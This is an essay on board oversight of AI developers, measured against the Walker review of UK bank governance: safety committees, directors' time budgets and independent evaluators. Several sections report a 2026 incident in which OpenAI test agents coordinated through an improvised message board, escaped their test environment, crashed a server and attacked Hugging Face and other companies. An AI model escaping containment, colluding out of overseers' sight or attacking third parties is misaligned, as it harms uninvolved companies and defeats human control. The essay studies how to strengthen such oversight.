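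OpenAI has a separate chair and chief executive, but Bret Taylor, its chair since November 2023, also runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. With that full-time job, he would struggle to meet Walker's expectations of a bank chair, either in ordinary years or in an emergency.

Two OpenAI directors who joined after the 2025 restructuring also run large banks. Robin Vince heads the American bank BNY, and David Vélez the digital bank Nubank. Both banks are big enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring. The two directors may therefore have a conflict of interest as well as little time for board work.

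### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, because they supervise charities. The terms it agreed in October 2025 protect the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee unusually strong powers:

- It oversees OpenAI's safety and security processes for developing and releasing models.
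- A contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over actions in this area.
- It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. UK bank directors have no such rule, because Walker left regulators to handle that conflict.

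The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and sits only on the nonprofit's board. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same regular information as its directors. He can therefore follow the business closely, but has no vote on its commercial decisions.

Within a year, OpenAI also had to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who observes the company's board without a vote. His appointment appears to satisfy the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which called for at least two such directors, including Kolter. California's wording is narrower because it refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October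 2025.

Christiano brings technical knowledge of AI to OpenAI's board, while HBOS's non-executives lacked comparable knowledge of banking. He joined as a critic, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision.

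Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted. This is better evidence of effective challenge than the RBS directors could offer when asked which proposals they had substantially changed. But Kolter's testimony does not show how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

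### An incident before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence:

1. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
2. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it was not required.
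3. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
4. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The committee's power to halt a release didn't help because OpenAI was still testing the models. Its authority also covers development, so it could have intervened, but only if it knew about the warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. At Barclays, concerns about LIBOR never reached the board risk committee.

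All the committee's members are part-time, and OpenAI has not disclosed how often they meet. There is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The 2025 terms entitle the nonprofit to use the company's employees and other resources, free of charge, where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. As written, this is stronger than Walker's Recommendation 2, though the staff would still be employees of the company they helped to oversee.

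The terms do not specify whether the committee can hire its own advisers, but they allow California's attorney general to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review certain major transactions. The September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority may give it a similar right, but OpenAI has not published the resolution.

OpenAI named two outside experts when it set up the committee in May 2024, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, both former US security officials. As with HSBC's advisers in 2010, this shows that outside help was available, but not whether anyone asked the advisers to look for dangers that management had missed.

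Employees are another source of information. In October 2026, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee a week after OpenAI fired them. They argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they disputed. If the researchers are right that colleagues are now afraid to speak openly, part-time directors will find it harder to learn anything that managers leave out of board papers.

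### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its chair, Daniela Amodei, is also its president, and her brother Dario is chief executive. Both are managers, whereas Walker wanted a non-executive chair who could, if necessary, lead the removal of the chief executive. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, the nearest equivalent to a UK senior independent director.

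Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the directors and can remove them. The seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

The Trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive could normally break a tie, so the Trust could not be sure of winning a vote.

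*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says the Trust can stop company decisions. Under the rules that loops examined, this power seems to be indirect. Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The Trust could then try to prevent the action through the directors it had appointed, but it would need them to agree or would have to replace them in time.

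Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The recent appointments give that view some support. Anthropic announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had become a trustee, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, followed in October. Bernanke has relevant experience from studying how financial crises spread, but neither he nor Stubbs made his career in AI safety.

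Being a trustee is also a part-time job. Bernanke is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, and Stubbs is staying on Harvard's faculty, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The reporter Cory Weinberg, citing one unnamed person, wrote that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. If so, they hear the directors' discussions first-hand. Their pay, like that of bank chairs, is a poor guide to how many hours they work.

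### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, so he is short of time, like the bank directors MPs criticised in 2009. He also brings useful experience from a heavily regulated industry, where he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, and later a White House official. Neither has made a career in AI research, so they probably depend on staff or advisers to judge a technical assessment of a model.

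It isn't clear that the committee can stop a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer such decisions to the board. The version of Anthropic's safety policy in force from October 2024 let the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, but they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Directors who learn of a decision at that stage can object, but they have less time to examine it than a committee whose approval the company needs.

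The Trust may have better access to outside advice. *The Filing*, a post on the blogging site DEV Community, says the Trust can request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. If that is correct, the arrangement is close to what Walker wanted from a risk committee's adviser, because the overseers would have a say in who checked management's work.

Anthropic has also begun to publish an annual account of progress towards its public purpose. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust. It is the nearest equivalent to the risk committee report in Walker's Recommendation 27.

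Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from some rules of Nasdaq, where it is listed. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the committee that nominates directors. The Trust elects its four directors separately, but Amodei still helps choose the other directors who will oversee the executives.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive of Meta and controls more than half of the votes with less than 15 per cent of the shares. Elon Musk holds both jobs at SpaceX and also runs Tesla. SpaceX gave him shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have most of its votes, but its chair and chief executive are different people, as at a UK bank. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, became chair in 2018, and Sundar Pichai is chief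 executive.

The founders of these companies can outvote all other shareholders, so the shareholder votes that Walker relied on would provide little check. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder is also the person the board is supposed to oversee.

Alphabet's audit and compliance committee and Meta's audit and risk oversight committee oversee risk in general. Google DeepMind leaves detailed decisions on dangerous capabilities to internal councils. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, these councils review the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold. Council members may know far more about AI than the directors, but most are managers and staff, so their review doesn't replace the board's.

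Several of Meta's directors also had demanding jobs in 2025. They included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash.

### The five boards compared

US securities rules require listed companies to report each year how often the board and its audit, pay and nominating committees met. Companies must also name any director who attended fewer than 75 per cent of meetings. They don't have to report how often a safety committee met or estimate how many days directors spent on board work. Anthropic and SpaceX listed in 2026, so they should make their first annual disclosures in 2027.

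The rules on advice are stronger. A listed company's audit committee can hire the lawyers and other advisers it needs for its duties, at the company's expense. An audit committee that oversees AI risk could therefore hire an independent expert on it. A separate safety committee has no such right under the listing rules. Its access to outside advice depends on its charter, so its claim to that advice may be weaker than the audit committee's, even though it is more specialised.

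In the table, "not disclosed" means the company is not known to have published an answer, and "unclear" means the main public accounts don't give a clear answer. The outside jobs listed for Alphabet and Meta are as of 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Daniela Amodei | John Hennessy | Mark Zuckerberg | Elon Musk |
| Is the chair also chief executive? | No | No, but she is president | No | Yes | Yes |
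| Examples of full-time jobs elsewhere | Heads of Sierra, BNY and Nubank | Head of Novartis | Professor at Caltech | Heads of Stripe and DoorDash | Musk runs Tesla |
| Board committee covering AI safety | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and risk committee | Audit and compliance committee, as part of general risk | Audit and risk oversight committee, as part of general risk | Unclear |
| Can the committee stop a release? | Yes | Unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear |
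| How often does it meet? | Not disclosed | Unclear | Published each year | Published each year | Unclear |
| Days expected of directors | Not disclosed | Unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Can it hire its own advisers? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Audit committee can |
| Has it named advisers on AI risk? | Two in 2024 | Unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear |

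### What the law asks of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Directors of an AI developer who never discussed dangerous models would risk a similar lawsuit. But the duty is to have some working system, so it doesn't specify how many days directors should spend or whom they should consult.

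California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover internal governance and the use of third parties to assess risks, but the law leaves most of the details to each developer.

Its most direct provision for boards concerns whistleblowing. A large developer must let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive it. Directors therefore see reports that managers did not write, although managers may still investigate the complaint and draft the response.

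The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to make the board or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing severe risks. A company can give this job to a board risk or audit committee. The code also expects an executive who does not run the risky business to support and monitor risk management, much like a bank's chief risk officer.

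| Walker's concern | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' time | No requirement | No requirement |
| A separate board committee | No requirement | One accepted way to assign oversight |
| Outside advice to the board | No requirement | No general requirement; outside assurance where appropriate |
| Outside tests of models | The company publishes its approach | Required for models with severe risks, with exceptions |

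An outside evaluator who finds that a model can help with a cyberattack gives the company valuable evidence. A board adviser's job is different and includes asking whether managers chose the right tests and whether the results justify a delay. Directors may see the evaluator's report but have no one independent to help them interpret it.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. This framework also commits OpenAI less firmly to involving outsiders than its older Preparedness Framework does. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards. Under the newer one, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The change resembles Walker's softening of Recommendation 25. The older framework remains in force, but OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for breaking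 the newer one.

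## Whether the bank model would work at AI developers

Walker designed his arrangements for banks. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, he based the case for a separate risk committee on the harm that banks and life insurers can do to people outside them, and wrote that he had made "no assessment of its potential applicability for other businesses". Much of the model would still help at an AI developer. But 33 days a year would probably be too few for a director who oversees safety, and more time would achieve little unless the director also had the power to block the company's actions.

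### Do AI developers meet Walker's test?

Walker treated banks differently because of the cost to taxpayers and because financial risk is their core business. He thought that the main risks in other companies lie in products, markets and supplies, and that financial risk matters less.

So far, AI developers have done little damage that compares with a bank rescue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies, including a customer of Modal Labs. These companies had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Fifteen state attorneys general asked for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. The incident harmed third parties, but the harm was tiny compared with the £850 billion of support for British banks.

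The case for special treatment therefore depends on what later models might do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and human extinction. If these warnings are even partly right, AI developers easily meet Walker's test. But nobody can calculate such losses in advance, and a director who finds them far-fetched will see little reason to give safety more time than any other subject.

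When a bank fails at taxpayers' expense, its shareholders lose their investment first. An AI developer, by contrast, could do great damage and stay profitable unless courts or customers made it pay, so its shareholders may have even less reason than a bank's to restrain the managers. This strengthens the case for close oversight, but it also reveals a weakness in Walker's version, which relied on regulators to protect the public.

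A risk committee at an AI developer would also need a different agenda from the one Walker recommended. He told bank risk committees to concentrate on "fundamental" risks such as borrowing, liquidity and bad loans, and worried that operational and IT risks would distract them. In his terms, AI agents escaping from a test environment would be an IT problem, so a developer that copied his recommendation word for word would tell its committee to spend less time on the kind of event it most needs to understand.

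### What the model would improve

Walker distinguished risks that banks had long experience of measuring from those where past experience could mislead. He warned that a danger could appear well within the normal audit cycle. AI developers face more risks where past experience could mislead, because a new model may be able to do things no earlier model could.

The Hugging Face incident developed within days. A committee that meets five times a year meets about every ten weeks, so a whole incident could start and end between meetings, even if members gave many more days to the scheduled ones. Walker's emergency rule would be more useful, because the chair could call a meeting the same day if somebody told the chair what was happening.

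The OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June had traced suspicious activity to an improvised message board that agents were using to move through the network, Axios reported. They apparently did not tell the senior people responsible for safety and security about this early enough.

A director with time to visit the security team might have heard about the message board, but would have needed a lot of luck to ask the right people in the ten days before the agents began planning their attack. A rule that staff must report certain events to the committee would be more reliable than visits, though visits may help directors decide which events the rule should cover.

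Campos and colleagues describe a more general cause of this problem. If a company rewards people at every level for good performance and good news, they may leave out some of the bad news when they report to the level above. Senior managers can then receive only a small fraction of what they need to judge a risk. Directors are one level further from the work, so they may get even less.

Some developers' written policies rely heavily on these filters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded published safety policies against standard risk management practice. It gave one developer 10 per cent for its system of reporting risk to senior management and the board, 25 per cent for its central risk function and nothing for internal audit. That developer's policy mentions a working group that decides which issues to raise with the board. The grades cover only the written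 policy, and the developer's practice may be better.

### One director's 33 days

The bank director's time budget can be adapted to OpenAI in the second half of 2026. A director who gives 33 days a year and sits on two committees, one of which oversees safety, would have 16.5 days for the half-year. If board meetings and papers, the strategy meeting, the annual meeting and the other committee took as much time as at a bank, they would use 12 of those days and leave 4.5 for safety.

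OpenAI released two major models in those six months, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. On 26 August it also published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

The budget assumes that:

- each model release comes with a safety report of 150 pages, which is a round number and not a count;
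- the director reads 15 pages of technical material an hour, for seven hours a day;
- the committee meets for half a day on each release, and for three half-days on the incident;
- the director spends half a day questioning staff or outside evaluators about each release, and another half-day about the incident.

| Task | Pages | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading two safety reports | 300 | 2.9 |
| Reading two reports on the incident | 128 | 1.2 |
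| Committee meetings on the releases | | 1.0 |
| Committee meetings on the incident | | 1.5 |
| Questioning staff and evaluators | | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **428** | **8.1** |

The director needs 8.1 days but has 4.5. If the other half of the year were equally busy, the job would take about 40 days, a little above Walker's range. Without the incident, the director would need 4.9 days, so 33 days a year would be nearly enough at a developer with no incidents.

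Safety reports of 250 pages each would add 1.9 days to the total. A director who read twice as fast would save two days but would still need six. The budget is probably too low, because it includes no training or internal papers. The director would also need drafts of the safety reports, since a company usually publishes the final version when it releases the model, which is too late for the committee to delay the release.

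The chair could fit in the same work much more easily. Two-thirds of a working year gives the chair about 75 days in six months, so 8.1 days would take up 11 per cent of the chair's time, compared with half of an ordinary director's. Walker's figure for the chair therefore suits an AI developer better than his figure for other directors.

Walker wanted risk committees to receive short papers and would have objected to 428 pages. The director could read ten-page summaries of all four documents in under three hours, but would then depend on whoever wrote them. A developer could reduce that danger by having the committee choose an outside adviser to write the summaries.

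### Who has proposed bank-style governance for AI

Campos and colleagues have set out one of the most complete proposals for bringing established risk management to AI developers. Most of them work at the nonprofit SaferAI, and their proposal draws on aviation and nuclear power as well as finance. They noted that developers' safety policies generally did not build on or refer to the existing risk management literature.

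Their division of responsibilities is close to Walker's:

- A senior manager owns each major risk and makes the decisions about it.
- A chief risk officer advises and challenges those managers, but owns none of the risks.
- A central risk team supports the chief risk officer and prepares information for the board.
- A board committee for risk or audit oversees the senior managers.
- Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee, and outside auditors add expertise that the company lacks.

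Campos and colleagues go further than Walker on audit, which he largely left unchanged because he thought the banks' main failures lay elsewhere. They also want developers to report incidents to regulators or industry bodies. Their account of board oversight supports Walker's structure, but it sets no number of days for directors and so does not test his time figures.

A dispute about OpenAI shows why a risk team should have a clear place in the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company could largely settle such a dispute by publishing who leads the team, whom that person reports to and who can remove them. Walker wanted the same things to be clear about a bank's chief risk officer.

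Others would rely more on people outside the company. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. They did not ask for a stronger board. Korbak and colleagues pointed to Sam Altman's public commitment on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Evaluators with that access would resemble a bank's supervisors or auditors more than Walker's occasional adviser to a committee.

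The two approaches can work together, but they differ in how far they trust a company to manage its own risks. Campos and colleagues expect a well-organised company to discover and control most of them, though they too want regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable. Korbak and colleagues doubt that any company can do this with only its own staff. The Hugging Face incident partly supports both views, since OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs and the company had no reliable way to act on them.

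The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales told Walker during the consultation that relying too much on board committees could be as dangerous as relying too much on regulators, because the whole board might discuss risk less. This would also be a serious problem at an AI developer. Directors who approve the budget for a new model affect how much pressure staff feel to release it, so they can't leave that pressure for two colleagues on a safety committee to deal with.

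### The objections

**No regulator approves AI developers' directors.** UK regulators, by contrast, can interview a bank's proposed chair. This difference is less of an obstacle to adopting the time figures, because UK regulators never required 30 to 36 days either. A developer could put a number of days in its directors' letters of appointment and publish it without waiting for a law.

The lack of a regulator matters more for checking directors' competence. A developer could ask an independent body to interview candidates, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do so for the board seats it fills. But a company that chooses its own examiner can ignore the result, so this check would be weaker than the one banks have.

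**AI has no agreed equivalent of capital.** A bank's risk committee can judge risk against capital and liquidity. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker also suggested that it track other measures, including exposure limits, credit ratings and stress test results. An AI safety committee has many test scores but no accepted way to convert them into a limit on the company's total risk.

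Campos and colleagues offer a possible substitute. Their method has five steps:

1. Set a limit on risk, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.
2. Describe step by step how the harm could happen, and ask experts to estimate the probabilities.
3. Choose a test result that would signal a dangerous level of ability.
4. Decide how strong the safeguards must be once a model reaches that result.
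5. Pause development if the safeguards are not strong enough.

In their invented example, a model that scored 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, would need a specified level of security, meant to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent.

Campos and colleagues compare the limit to a budget that the developer can divide among different risks. Suppose the limit for a certain size of disaster is 1 per cent a year, and the developer allots 0.6 percentage points to cyberattacks and 0.4 to biological weapons. If a new model raises the estimate for cyberattacks to 0.9, the total becomes 1.3, and the developer must strengthen its safeguards, reduce the other risk or stop. A director with no technical training could follow that calculation and ask which option the managers had chosen.

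The difficulty is estimating the risk. If one expert puts the risk from cyberattacks at 0.2 per cent and another at 3 per cent, the committee can't tell whether the company is within its limit. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to link a model's abilities to real damage. They also think regulators should set the limit, as American regulators do for aircraft, where the standard is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set such a limit.

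Capital's main advantage is that it still helps when every director has misjudged a risk, as RBS's directors did. Even a good substitute would lack this advantage. A test threshold works only if the test detects the danger. An AI developer can set money aside for compensation, but it can't hold a reserve that reverses the release of a dangerous model. Because its directors have less to fall back on when their judgement fails, that judgement matters more than a bank director's.

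**Founders can outvote the board.** Spending more days on board work will not help directors of Meta or SpaceX overrule a founder who controls most of the votes. A well-informed director can try to persuade the founder, object on the record or resign. These options have some value, because a resignation over safety would attract attention from regulators and staff, but they all rely on the founder or somebody outside the company to act.

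A developer can limit this problem by contract, as OpenAI has done with its safety committee's right of approval. If a founder won't agree to such a limit, only the law can impose one. Walker's model doesn't solve this, because it relies on shareholders' votes.

**Qualified people often have ties to the industry.** The careers of the three dismissed researchers show how small the field is. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers. Campos and colleagues cite research by both Korbak and Balesni, and one of their co-authors was at Redwood Research while working on the framework. One of the people who later investigated the Hugging Face incident also came from Redwood.

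None of this implies that anyone acted improperly. But a committee that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer would have few technical experts left. Banks had a similar problem with their advisers. A developer could ask directors and advisers to disclose their past employers, shareholdings and current clients. It could also pair an AI specialist with somebody who has overseen safety in aviation or nuclear power. The person from outside AI would know less about models, but might recognise a weak safety argument and would have fewer friends in the industry who could influence their judgment.

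**More hours do not give directors the power to stop a release.** This objection is correct, because a director who spends 60 days finding a problem still needs some way to act on it. For banks, Walker relied on the chief risk officer's veto and on boards delaying products they did not understand.

Even a veto over releases would be too narrow. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A committee could review every release and never see such a model. Campos and colleagues note that an AI system can cause harm during training, whereas an aircraft becomes dangerous mainly once it flies. A safety committee therefore needs authority over training and internal use, including the power to halt a test.

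### What OpenAI's dismissals reveal about outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can give directors information that does not come from managers, but only if their findings reach the board in a usable form. Someone inside the company usually has to give the evaluators access and explain what they are looking at. Korbak did this for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI dismissed him about a month after METR published its report.

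OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

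The researchers gave three different explanations of what happened to them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in a meeting, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

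Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had discussed this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers denied leaking information to the press. They had heard a rumour about a memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

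Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers are describing their own conduct. Even by the researchers' account, the stated reason for dismissing Wang did not involve an outside evaluator. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for working with METR. They are better evidence that the rules were unclear, since Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies during the investigation.

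Unclear rules about what employees may tell outside evaluators can harm a board whether or not Korbak shared too much. If he did, managers will be more reluctant to let evaluators in, and if he did not, the next employee in his position will tell them less. Either way, the evaluators and the directors who rely on them learn less. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help protect the company's secrets as well as its staff.

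The investigation shows how much the terms of access matter. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first planned for two days, then twice invited them back. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI was more open than most companies are after an embarrassing failure.

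But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reported, which left out the warning signs in May and June. Directors could read an independent analysis of how the agents had cooperated, but they had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report to learn why staff had allowed the test to continue. Why staff allowed it is probably the more important question for a board, because it concerns the managers.

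OpenAI (2026) says that outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, helped check the findings of its own review. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the review, chose the advisers, set the dates for METR's work or met the investigators without managers present. In a separate post, OpenAI described how outside assessments inform its decisions about releasing models, so an evaluator can influence those decisions without speaking to a director.

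### What each part would need

Two-thirds of a working year is a sensible starting point for the chair's time commitment, but a developer whose chair is an executive would first have to appoint a non-executive one. The chair's letter of appointment should repeat Walker's rule that the role takes priority over the chair's other work in an emergency. It should also require staff to telephone the chair about certain events, such as an agent leaving a test environment, because otherwise the chair may be free to respond but not know about the event.

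Members of the safety committee would probably need 40 to 45 days, with a written promise of more time after a serious incident. Other directors could stay within Walker's range. The appointment letter should state how many of the days are for safety, because commercial business could easily fill all 40 when a developer is raising money or buying another company. The 40-to-45-day estimate is a guess based on one company's workload over six months, so the board should compare it with a record of days worked and revise it after a year.

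The committee's agenda should start with what the company's models can do and how well the safeguards work, including for models the company never intends to sell. It should meet on fixed dates and whenever a model reaches an agreed test result. It also needs the power to stop training, testing, internal use and release. It could delay useful work by mistake, so it should give written reasons for each decision to stop and review it within a set period.

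**Outside advice.** In his July draft, Walker expected outside input in the normal course. That would suit a company whose main risks are new better than his weaker final wording. The committee should choose the evaluator, set the questions for an investigation and the period it covers, and receive the findings at the same time as the managers. It should also meet the evaluator at least once without the managers present.

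The employee who works with the evaluator needs some protection too. The safety committee could review any dismissal of that employee before it took effect, hear from both the employee and the evaluator, and suspend the employee's access in the meantime. At OpenAI, the researchers wrote to the committee only after they had lost their jobs. A board veto over each dismissal, which Walker recommended for chief risk officers, would go too far because it could shield somebody who had misused confidential information.
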